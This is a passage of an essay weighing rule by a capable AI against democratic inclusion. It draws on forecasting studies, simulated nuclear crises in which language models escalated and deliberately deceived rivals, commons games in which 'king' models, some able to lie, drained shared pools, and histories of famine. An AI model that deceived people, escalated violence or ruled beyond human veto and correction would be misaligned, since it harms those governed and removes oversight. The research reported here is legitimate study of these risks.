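If severity was the only relevant difference between the cases, closing the ports reduced hunger in both kinds of shortage. A ruler that relied on the bottom row would keep the ports open and make hunger worse, even with accurate forecasts.

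*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

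A forecaster can approach the causal question by estimating the outcome separately for every combination of background conditions. AI has an advantage here because ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but takes an AI only a modest amount of computing. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The institute is developing a test that uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

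People also react to policies, sometimes before they take effect. If an AI ruler always closed the ports once it put the chance of hunger above 30%, merchants could study the satellite images it used and ship their grain abroad early. Past shortages would then be a poor guide, because no earlier government had been so predictable.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies that raised alarm about AI judgement in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries, and most of the models escalated conflicts, often suddenly and unpredictably. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive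 than the experts' and changed with the scenario.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes a more elaborate test, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

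At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In 16 games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because simulated accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

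The game's design partly explains this. The models were trying to win a contest between states, and in some scenarios the attacker was told that the opportunity might not come again. Restraint also lost games. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back, and the other models exploited this to beat it every time. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. In their written reasoning, models often treated backing down as a signal of weakness to every other rival. Payne suggests that the models may also lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or may have absorbed Cold War writing that treated tactical weapons as usable, but his experiment cannot test either idea.

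In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues published a much larger test that found far less nuclear use. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, advised a government on one decision at a time, choosing from a short list of options. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and gave every version to each model five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

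The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they look. A small risk on each decision adds up over a long crisis. With a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, the chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, is

1 − 0.981¹⁶ ≈ 26%.

Payne's models also faced opponents who escalated, and sometimes a deadline. An AI ruler would face both pressures, which are absent when an adviser answers a single question.

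The models' advice was also unstable in the larger test. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An AI ruler could reduce this problem by running each question a hundred times and taking the most common answer, but that would not necessarily make its advice more cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

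Models have become better strategists since 2024, but not noticeably more peaceful. Lamparth's team found that models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents, while the models Payne tested formed accurate pictures of their rivals and deliberately deceived them. Willingness to escalate often won Payne's game, so his results don't show that the models misjudged their situation. They are more relevant to what a capable system will do with the goal it has, which is a question of benevolence as much as competence.

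The two 2026 studies don't show that people would have done better, because neither included human players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons of models and humans in realistic geopolitical simulations are still scarce. No government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but Payne points out that this may be partly luck, because nobody can study the crises that would have followed a different decision.

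### Shared stocks and the AI as king

A fishery is a small version of many political problems, because everyone gains from restraint but each user gains from taking more. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The lake collapses if fewer than 5 units are left, according to *Theory of Scene* (2026). The group can therefore catch 50 units a month indefinitely. If it catches 60 a month, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, which is too few for a third catch of 60.

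Only a small fraction of the models in GovSim, a simulation of fishing on a shared lake, kept the fish from running out. Most failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their catch, according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026). GovSim gave every agent equal power, but Borah's own simulation, from May 2026, also tested what happens when one agent has more.

Four copies of the same model draw money from a pool of $120 that doubles in the same way, for up to 12 rounds. In one version, all four are equal. In another, a "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a "king" moves last and can take everything that is left. In the harshest version, the king also announces the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs for each entry.

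| Model | All equal | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate was 64.9% lower on average in the games with a boss or king, and the pool collapsed sooner when the ruler took more.

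These kings were not benevolent, since each had its own payoff to maximise. But they didn't need to be benevolent to preserve the pool. An agent's payoff in a round is

(amount taken) / 3 + (amount left in the pool) / 4.

Suppose the three peasants each take $15, their fair share of what the pool can sustain. A king who takes the remaining $75 gets 25 points and ends the game. A king who also takes $15 gets 5 + 15 = 20 points a round, or 240 over all 12 rounds. A selfish king who plans ahead would therefore wait until the last round to take the rest, and the king did this in the runs of GPT-4o and o3 that Borah examined closely.

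The other models seemed to understand this too. Borah gave six of them separate questions about whether to take the maximum now or hold back for a higher total, and all six answered at least 92% correctly. In another quiz, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, yet its pool collapsed within two rounds in every game with a king. These models could foresee the results but did not choose the policy that served the aim, which is the other half of competence, and testing an AI ruler's knowledge of economics would not have revealed that failure.

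A ruler with unlimited power is only one possible arrangement. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) gives groups of agents elected leaders and contends that leadership can improve how they deliberate about a common resource. The newest successor to GovSim, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026), removes the fixed rules. Five agents share a fishery, write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws can fine agents for catching too much, move resources between them or expel a member.

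In the hardest setting, fishing alone could not support all five agents. They readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. A single ruler would not have needed the vote, so this result favours the competence argument more than Borah's does. It is harder to say whether the voters made a mistake, because such a law would have sacrificed some members to save the rest, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether to pass it.

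### What tests can show about rare decisions

Forecasting scores, like the usual measures of good government, give little weight to disasters. An average Brier score, where lower is better, counts a question about a famine the same as one about next month's share prices. If a forecaster answers 1,000 questions and gives no chance to a famine that then happens, the mistake adds only 0.001 to the average compared with a perfect answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, language models improve by about 0.016 a year on ForecastBench, so one year of ordinary progress would offset about sixteen such mistakes.

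Simulated disasters would be a more direct test. If an AI handled 10,000 simulated droughts without failure, researchers could be 95% confident that its failure rate on such droughts was below about 3 in 10,000. That limit applies only to droughts like the simulated ones. Suppose 1 real drought in 100 comes with something nobody had simulated, such as a civil war that cuts the railways, and the AI fails in half of those. Its failure rate in real droughts would then be at least 50 in 10,000, more than sixteen times the upper limit from the tests.

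In a small example from Payne's games, Claude's method of predicting its opponents worked until an opponent's situation changed. When there was no deadline, its predictions of opponents' moves were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. In a game with a deadline, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. It expected a nuclear demonstration, rated at 250 points, but GPT-5.2 issued a strategic nuclear threat, rated at 850, and won.

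The best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when the past is a poor guide. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, which found that forecasts were generally accurate but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

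Hardly any forecasts about the gravest risks can be scored yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* followed up on 169 people who had made forecasts in 2022 about long-term threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. By mid-2025 the institute could score only 38 near-term questions. A person or an AI that answers those correctly may still be wrong about the chance of extinction this century.

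Defenders of the competence argument can fairly reply that these results will soon be out of date. The bots' deficit against the Metaculus professionals shrank from about 20 points to 0.26 in a year, and developers have released newer models than most of those in the crisis and shared-resource tests. An AI ruler would presumably be far more capable than any of these models.

That reply is convincing for forecasting, where there is a clear trend, but the other tests show no such trend. GPT-5 is newer and generally more capable than GPT-4o, yet its pool never survived a game with a king, while GPT-4o's always survived unless the king could lie. The models in those games could mostly identify the right answer already, so a lack of knowledge may not explain the failures.

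Neither AI systems nor human governments have a tested record on rare disasters such as engineered pandemics, so the shortage of evidence doesn't automatically favour human governments. But historians can study what went wrong in the many famines, civil wars and massacres that elected governments and dictatorships have faced, while AI rulers have no history to study.

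## The argument that political exclusion causes disasters

Opponents of the competence argument care more about what people can do when a government judges badly than about how well it judges. Their argument depends on what it means to be excluded from power.

### Exclusion from power and exclusion of interests

People are excluded from power when they have no effective way to influence, punish or stop those who govern them. Their interests are excluded when the government gives their welfare no weight. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Young children have no vote, yet most governments give their welfare some weight. A small minority may have votes, newspapers and lawyers, but ministers may still never consider its welfare because no party needs its support.

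Both conditions differ from having an incompetent or malicious ruler. Suppose a government leaves the ports open during the grain shortage and people in the north starve. If ministers misread the harvest figures, they were incompetent. If they read the figures correctly but gave northern lives no weight, they excluded the northerners' interests, and if they wanted northerners to die, they were malicious. Whatever the ministers' reasons, the northerners lacked power if they had no vote, newspaper or court they could use to fight the decision.

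An AI ruler could read every petition and often change its mind in response. Its subjects would still lack power in this sense, because their influence would last only as long as the ruler chose to listen.

### The premises and the gap between them

The exclusion argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Political disasters fall mainly on people who cannot sanction or stop their rulers.
2. The lack of that power is a main cause of the disasters.
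3. An AI ruler would leave everyone it governs without that power.
4. Therefore the AI's competence would not remove the danger.

The third premise is true by definition. The first is a claim about history, and the best-known evidence for it is the economist Amartya Sen's thesis that famines do not occur in functioning democracies. But epidemics and financial crises harm many voters too. The first premise could also be true without the second, because people without power are usually also poor, and poverty alone might explain why they die first in a famine.

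Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Exclusion from power might be a main cause of disasters but deadly only under ignorant or cruel rulers, just as dry grass is a main cause of wildfires but burns only when something ignites it. An AI ruler is by assumption neither ignorant nor cruel.

To close this gap, defenders of the argument have to explain how exclusion causes disasters. Rulers may not learn of the harm they are doing (the information channel), they may have no reason to care about it (the incentive channel), or they may continue because nobody can stop them (the power channel).

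### Harm that rulers do not learn about

In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats democracy as a way of pooling information scattered among many people. She follows the pragmatist John Dewey in comparing policies to experiments. People in different circumstances notice different results, and they bring those results to the government's attention through elections, protests and open argument.

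Anderson's example is community forestry in South Asia, where local groups manage the forests. She argues that the groups learned less than they could have because they suppressed women's participation. *Environmental Wealth and Gender Justice* reports that women in the region faced worsening shortages of the forest products they needed every day as community groups multiplied, even though experts had come to agree that communities can be the best protectors of forests. This could happen if a committee of men banned cutting, saw the trees recover and counted the ban a success, while women who had to walk further for firewood had no way to raise the problem at its meetings.

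The example shows how exclusion can hide a policy's costs, but it is limited evidence about catastrophes. A firewood shortage is far less serious than a famine. Some of the men presumably ate meals cooked on that firewood and knew it was getting scarce, so part of the trouble may have been that they did not care enough. The groups were also supposed to be democratic and inclusive, which suggests that a democratic constitution does not guarantee everyone a say.

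A capable AI could learn much of what the committee missed. It could estimate how far women were walking from phone records, or ask them. The political theorist Daniel A. Bell, who defends rule by officials chosen for merit, points out that open deliberation does not require voting. An unelected government can consult randomly selected groups of citizens, and China has experimented with doing so.

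*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* offers a partial reply. It defends a "necessary interlocutor" principle: others may understand our interests better than we do, but only if they discuss those interests with us. This replaces the claim, made by many democrats, that each person is the best judge of their own interests, which the article gives up because people are often weak-willed or too optimistic about their own prospects. Discussion is necessary partly because people know things about their circumstances that outsiders do not, such as what it takes to get a welfare payment out of a corrupt office. A policy can also fail because of how people feel about it. For example, a patient who fears intravenous treatment may stay away from the clinic even if the doctor's plan is good.

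An AI ruler could satisfy this principle better than any parliament, by talking at length with every citizen every month. But the article argues that taking away people's votes also makes communication with them worse. Politicians who need someone's vote have a reason to talk to them, and a state that classes people as incompetent encourages others to discount what they say. Some of those people will doubt their own justified complaints, and others will stop making them.

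A benevolent AI would have reason to talk to people even without needing their votes, and it would not class some citizens as less competent than others. But its authority would rest on knowing better than all of them. A farmer who noticed the new seed failing might assume the AI had already taken this into account, and say nothing. If millions of people reasoned this way, the AI would lose the reports it most needed. Nobody has tested how likely that is, but it seems the most plausible way for a very capable ruler to miss information its citizens have.

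Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, distinguishes voluntary misrule, in which rulers knowingly favour themselves, from involuntary misrule, in which they try to be impartial but misjudge other people's needs. They misjudge these needs because they have never lived as those people do, or because stereotypes affect their judgement. Vandamme assumes that rulers are both fallible and morally imperfect. A truly benevolent AI would not commit voluntary misrule, but it could still commit involuntary misrule, because it has no first-hand experience of the lives it governs.

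Scoby (2022), in *Why Don't We Just Let The Wise Rule?!*, gives the example of a law that makes night school compulsory for everyone without full political rights. Nobody deciding on the law would have to attend. An AI ruler likewise would not have to live under any of the laws it made. But because an AI belongs to no class, it might misjudge everyone's needs a little without neglecting any one group as badly as human rulers often do.

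### Rulers who have no reason to care

Elected politicians have to care about some people's welfare to keep their jobs. Unelected rulers without this incentive may simply pursue their own interests, but *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that even well-meaning ones would neglect people without votes. Privileged people tend to avoid learning how their advantages harm others because it is unpleasant.

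The article supports this with an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007), in which players divided money between themselves and a stranger. When players could see that one option gave them slightly more and the stranger much less, they tended to choose the fairer option. In another version, players did not know whether the option that paid them more would help or hurt the stranger, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. More players took the larger payment in this version, and most of those who acted selfishly had chosen not to click.

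A test of political knowledge would not catch such people, because they can state the facts but avoid thinking about them when they make decisions. Giving the neglected group the vote helps, because politicians must then persuade its members. According to the article, though, this works only for groups large enough or well enough placed to affect an election.

Benevolence would remove only the incentive problem. An AI ruler would have no savings, neighborhood or flattering self-image to protect. If it truly aimed at the good of everyone it governed, it would always have a reason to find out how its choices affected them. The comparison assumes that it has this aim, though whether anyone could rely on that is a separate question.

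### Harm that nobody can stop

A ruler who knows and cares about people's suffering can still make it worse. The AI might close the ports because of a flaw in its crop model, or because it gave clinics less weight than its subjects would. Capability makes such errors rarer and benevolence rules out bad intentions, but neither gives anyone a way to reopen the ports. By definition, subjects cannot overrule an AI ruler, so the power channel remains under any AI ruler.

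How much political exclusion matters depends on how well people would use power if they had it. Suppose an AI gets 98 of every 100 hard decisions right, and people can veto any of them. If they block 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, they will block 1.8 wrong decisions and 4.9 right ones per 100. The veto then does more good than harm only if an average wrong decision would do more than about 2.7 times as much harm as blocking an average right one.

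The veto is clearly worth having when a wrong decision would cause a famine and blocking the right one would only delay it by a month, until the AI can propose it again. But during an epidemic, blocking a justified quarantine might kill as many people as any mistake. The power channel therefore matters most for disasters that ordinary people can recognise.

### Preventing capture of the state

In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg develops the power channel into a general defence of democracy. He values democracy because it is the system least open to capture by one class, group or individual that would make the state serve only its own interests. He does not think elections express the will of the people.

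Bagg tests this idea by comparing rule by the able with science and government departments, which already select people for ability. In science, leading researchers choose their successors and pass on their biases, as in nineteenth-century racist anthropology. But science has no single centre, so dissenters could find a place to work and eventually win the argument. Most scientific questions also have little effect on who gets money or power, so outsiders have less reason to try to control the answers. Government departments are centralised and decide who gets what, but they answer to elected politicians, whom voters can replace.

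A government of the able would have neither safeguard. It would be centralised, it would decide who gets what, and its leaders would choose their own successors. Any bias would therefore grow over time, and the people it harmed could only hope their rulers would give up power voluntarily.

An AI ruler fits this description closely. Engineers would have to update it or replace it with a newer model. If the AI approved its own updates, a flaw in its judgement could affect which successor it chose. If a group of engineers approved them, anyone seeking power would gain more by controlling that group than any other in the country.

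Several objections weaken the argument. An AI that stays benevolent has by definition not been captured, so Bagg's argument counts against AI rule mainly over time, as updates and attacks accumulate. *Avoiding capture*, a review that calls Bagg's later book on the subject excellent, objects that the book's near-exclusive focus on domination by the very wealthy may limit what it can explain. An AI ruler could do great harm without serving any rich person's interests. Bell adds that well-funded minorities already get their way in elected governments. Bagg accepts that corruption can last a long time in democracies, but replies that voters always have at least one tool for ending it.

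### Democratic control of catastrophic risk

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) apply similar reasoning to threats that could kill a large part of humanity. They criticise the small community of researchers who study human extinction for relying on the values of an unrepresentative elite, and they want ordinary citizens to decide which risks are worth taking. They give three reasons. Human survival is a shared project, so excluding anyone's views requires a compelling justification. Large and diverse groups make fewer mistakes in the long run. Democracy is also a fail-safe, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a policy that could kill many of them.

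The claim about diverse groups relies on Hong and Page's theorem, but even sympathetic readers doubt that the theorem can fully support it. Vandamme reports the objection that the theorem gives reasons to include many kinds of people, but not to include everyone or to give them equal power. The theorem also doesn't show that a diverse group of people would outperform an AI much more capable than any of them.

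The fail-safe is more relevant to an AI ruler. Cremer and Kemp warn that governments use frightening threats to justify emergency powers, which they then keep. They also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. This is a correlation, and countries that write many such powers into law may differ in other ways. But it counts against the common assumption that a ruler free of legal limits handles emergencies better.

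Cremer and Kemp's main example both supports and weakens their argument. During the Cold War, the United States gave its president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which could kill tens of millions of people within half an hour. Voters and legislators have no part in the decision. This is a clear case of political exclusion, but it arose in a representative system, and decades of elections have not ended it. Cremer and Kemp also note that voters would refuse such risks only if they knew that they themselves could be affected. A fail-safe that depends on voters' knowledge will work poorly against secret weapons programmes or experiments that few people understand.

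### Four combinations of competence and inclusion

The competence and exclusion arguments agree about some governments and disagree about others.

| | People can sanction or stop the ruler | People are excluded from power |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent ruler** | Few catastrophes on both arguments | Few on the competence argument, many on the exclusion argument |
| **Incompetent ruler** | Many on the competence argument, few on the exclusion argument | Many on both arguments |

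The AI ruler belongs in the top right cell, with other competent rulers whose people are excluded from politics. An elected government with excellent AI advisers would be in the top left. Brennan would put many of today's democracies in the bottom left, and a blundering dictatorship belongs in the bottom right.

Few people would defend either argument in such a pure form. If both competence and inclusion help, the question is which helps more. Applied to all four cells, the earlier invented figures (2 or 10 grave mistakes per 100 hard decisions, 95% or 50% of them corrected in time) give these numbers of catastrophes per 1,000 decisions:

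| | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | 1 | 10 |
| **Incompetent** | 5 | 50 |

The AI ruler still causes twice as many catastrophes as an error-prone democracy, but only a fifth as many as an error-prone dictatorship. A competent government that can be removed causes by far the fewest.

To find out which argument is closer to the truth, historians would have to look at the two cells where the predictions differ. Cases for the top right cell are harder to find, because many rulers who excluded their people from power also cared little about them. The disasters they caused may have happened because they had little incentive to prevent them. A benevolent AI would not have that problem, so evidence from such rulers would make an AI ruler look more dangerous than it is. The most useful cases would be capable, well-meaning governments that nobody could remove.

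### People without votes in democracies

Elected governments also exclude people. Foreigners, children and people not yet born cannot vote them out, though government decisions can ruin or kill them. Bell argues, in Bagg's summary, that long-established democracies have treated people without votes badly, from the slaves of Athens and the American South to Palestinians in Israel and today's migrant workers. Bell also accuses democracies of passing poverty and violence on to foreigners, and the harm from climate change on to future generations.

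This record supports the second premise of the exclusion argument, since one would expect such a record if powerlessness causes harm. But it also weakens the case for representative systems. If they too leave billions of people powerless, a benevolent AI that gave those people's interests proper weight might cause fewer disasters overall.

The objection is weaker for foreigners than it first appears. Suppose the exported grain feeds a poorer country, and closing the ports would save 10,000 people in the north but cause 30,000 deaths abroad. An elected cabinet has strong reasons to close them. A benevolent ruler could close them for the same reasons, because as defined here it aims at the good of everyone it governs, and it does not govern the people abroad. Only an AI with a wider aim, or one that ruled both countries, would do better by foreigners. Foreigners do at least have their own governments,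 which can bargain and retaliate.

A benevolent AI's aims would include children's welfare. But in a democracy, children also have parents who vote, and they will one day be able to vote themselves. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* notes that children eventually reach the voting age, whereas rulers who rely on a competence test can keep people unqualified forever by neglecting their education. Under an AI ruler, people would be excluded from power at every age.

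The objection is strongest for future people. They cannot vote against decisions made before they are born, so a representative system gives them no more power than an AI ruler would. The two systems can differ only in how much weight they give future people's interests, and elected politicians have well-known reasons to give those interests little weight. The exclusion argument therefore offers hardly any reason to prefer elected government for preventing slow disasters that mostly harm people born later. It offers more reason to prefer it for preventing nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, because living voters are also in danger and have their own reasons to demand protection.

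Giving future people full weight is also dangerous. Cremer and Kemp mention a low estimate that 10 quadrillion people could still be born even if humanity never leaves the Earth. If so, a policy that lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten million would save a billion future lives on average. An AI ruler that counted every life equally could let hundreds of millions of living people die for such a policy and consider the result a large gain. Cremer and Kemp think it vanishingly unlikely that ordinary citizens would agree to such a trade, but an AI ruler would not need their agreement. An AI that gave future people less weight would avoid the trade, but it would also lose much of its advantage over elected governments.

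## Whether incompetence or exclusion caused past famines, civil wars and massacres

So few rulers have been capable, well-meaning and impossible to remove that counting disasters under each kind of government tells us little about how such a ruler would perform. It is more useful to examine particular disasters and ask what the rulers knew, what they wanted and who could have stopped them.

### Sen's famine thesis

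Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, claims that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The famines he lists struck Ireland and India under British rule, the Soviet Union in the 1930s, China around 1960, and later Ethiopia, Somalia, Sudan and North Korea. Sen (1998), in *Insurance Against Famine*, includes "modern technocratic dictatorships" among the regimes that have had famines, so he evidently does not think expertise at the top is enough to prevent them.

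Sen argues that famines kill the poor, often because they cannot pay for food, and that a government can save them by restoring their incomes, for example by hiring them for public works. He considers this easy for any government that makes a serious effort. A government that faces elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers has to make that effort, while a dictatorship can let people die and stay in office. India in 1973, and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, got through terrible droughts or other natural disasters without a famine, although all three were poor.

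If famines are that easy to prevent, the competence argument loses one of its best examples, because an ordinary cabinet with a strong reason to act would do nearly as well as an AI ruler.

The thesis is hard to test because people disagree about which countries count as democracies. The blog post *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) discusses Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe, where the authorities harassed journalists but newspapers could still have reported a famine. It concludes that Zimbabwe was a democracy in the sense relevant to Sen's theory, since Mugabe could not keep ruling against the people's wishes. Few people would have called it a functioning democracy. Classifying such cases only after seeing whether people starved makes the thesis true by definition.

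The thesis is also narrow. Jean Drèze and Sen themselves calculated in the 1980s that nearly four million fewer Indians would have died each year if India had had China's death rate. Elections and newspapers had stopped the sudden catastrophes that make headlines, but not the steady deaths from poor nutrition and health care.

### China, 1959 to 1961

China's Great Famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, more than any other famine in history, most of them in the countryside. The usual explanation was that the harvest of 1959 failed and the state took too much grain from the villages. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. By their estimate, rural areas still had about 2,329 calories per person per day after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest. People needed roughly 804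 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. There was enough food on average, so some places must have had far too little.

Death rates were higher in the regions that grew more grain per person. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, Meng and colleagues reconstructed the harvests from weather, soil, land and population data. They also checked the pattern in 511 counties by counting how many people born in each year were still alive in 1990.

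They blame the way the government collected grain. It fixed each region's quota in advance, using harvests from two or more years earlier, and took a larger share from productive regions. It did not lower the quota when a harvest fell short. In their invented example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. In one year out of five, both harvests fall by 20%. The government sets the quotas so that all three eat the same amount on average.

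| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | gets 134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year the better farming region starves. The two regions together grow 336 tons, enough for 112 tons each if the government could change the quotas after the harvest. Meng and colleagues estimate that the rigid quotas explain 32% to 43% of the deaths. They cite another study that attributes about 16% of them to political radicalism, which led provinces to collect more.

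China's leaders knew little about harvests, partly through no fault of their own. The country had poor roads and few rural telephones, and the government often needed more than a year to establish what a region had produced. About seven men made virtually all the decisions on grain collection. But the leaders also made themselves more ignorant, because a political purge in 1957 removed many of the statisticians who would have estimated the next harvests, and Mao Zedong cut his top committee's meetings from twice a week to six a year. In July 1959, before that year's collection, the defence minister Peng Dehuai warned of famine. Many leaders did not believe that harvests had fallen, or blamed any shortage on lax enforcement of collective farming, and Mao dismissed Peng. The government began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died.

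China's leaders did not aim to starve the peasants, who were the Communist Party's main supporters. In 1957 Mao warned officials not to repeat Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain. But the leaders wanted grain to feed the cities and to export in exchange for industrial equipment. When they finally cut urban rations, they usually kept them above subsistence.

Nobody outside this small group could stop them. Peasants could not legally store their own grain or move to a region that had more. Some local officials handed over the full quota because they feared punishment, and others because they trusted the government to send food back. Sen points out that the policies went uncriticised for three years because China had no opposition parties, free press or competitive elections.

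Supporters of an AI ruler can fairly argue that better information would have prevented part of this famine. An AI with satellite images of the fields would not have needed a year to learn the size of the harvest, and it could have changed every quota within days. Good intentions without timely information would not have been enough. In an earlier version of their paper, Meng and colleagues modelled a planner who wanted to maximise everyone's total welfare but had to set quotas in advance. When harvests fell, that planner also took too much from the most productive regions.

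That does not explain why the leaders ignored Peng, one of their own ministers, who warned them in time to reduce the collection. Nobody could force them to take the warning seriously. The purges that silenced critics also removed the people who counted the grain. Excluding people from power was one of the causes of incompetence in China, so historians cannot neatly divide the deaths between the two.

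China's experience after the famine counts somewhat against the exclusion argument, because the country remained a one-party state but had no more famines. The government cut its collections from almost 30% of the grain harvest in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, and began importing more grain than it exported. Rulers whom nobody could remove had learned from their mistake, though only after millions of deaths. The new policy has also not been tested as severely, since no later harvest fell by as much per person as the 1959 harvest.

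### Bengal, 1943

The Bengal famine killed perhaps two to three million people in a province of British India. Bengal had elected ministers, but only a minority of adults could vote. The governor, the viceroy and the war cabinet in London controlled the most important decisions, and Bengalis could not remove any of them.

Officials misjudged the situation because they looked mainly at how much food the province had, and the shortfall did not seem large enough for a famine. But war spending had pushed up the price of rice faster than rural labourers' wages had risen. Sen's research in the 1980s found that many people starved because they could not afford food. A government with better economists might have foreseen this.

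Yet officials already had instructions for such a crisis. The colonial government's famine codes, written after 1880, told administrators to watch for falling harvests and rising food prices, and to respond with public works and relief centres. According to Besley and Burgess's *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), the codes did not guarantee early or energetic action. Major famines followed in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. By 1943, the government had known how to prevent a famine for sixty years but still did not reliably use that knowledge.

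The colonial government's priority was winning the war. It made sure workers in Calcutta's war industries had food, while London repeatedly refused to provide the ships the viceroy requested to import grain. In August 1943 *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, defied official pressure and published photographs of the dying. Parliament debated the famine that autumn, and relief improved. In a passage quoted by ThePrint, Sen argues that public criticism and parliamentary pressure would have kept the officials from thinking as they did.

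Sen's claim is about competence as well as incentives, because officials who had to defend their theory of the food supply in public would have found its flaws sooner. An AI ruler probably would not have made this mistake, since the effect of prices on poor people's diets is elementary economics. A benevolent one also would not have treated Bengali lives as a minor concern. The Bengal famine is therefore strong evidence against rule by indifferent foreigners, but weaker evidence against an AI ruler.

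### Newspapers, relief and the Bihar drought

India kept versions of the famine codes after independence, but elections and newspapers changed the pressure on the officials who applied them. To measure the effect of that pressure, Besley and Burgess compared how much food and disaster relief sixteen Indian state governments provided when harvests fell or floods damaged crops between 1958 and 1992.

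Governments responded more where people read more newspapers. When food production fell by 10%, a state with median circulation increased public food distribution by 1%, while a state at the 75th percentile increased it by 2.28%. The effect came from newspapers in local languages rather than those in English or Hindi, presumably because local papers covered local disasters and reached more of the people who needed help. Governments also responded more where turnout was higher and party competition was closer. Richer states were no more responsive than poorer ones.

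Newspaper readers may differ from other people in ways that also affect relief, such as education. Besley and Burgess therefore looked only at differences in circulation that they could trace to who owned the newspapers, and found an even larger effect. This method works only if ownership affects relief solely through circulation, which nobody can fully verify. The study also measured relief, not deaths, and every state in it was democratic. The politicians did not always respond to need, since states distributed about 15% more food in election years and the years before them.

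Besley and Burgess explain their results with a model that has three kinds of politician. Altruists always do as much as they can for people in need, selfish politicians do nothing, and opportunists help if it will win them votes. Newspapers change only what opportunists do. A benevolent AI ruler would be an altruist in this model, so a free press would not make it try harder. But the model assumes that the politician knows who needs help, which China's leaders did not know.

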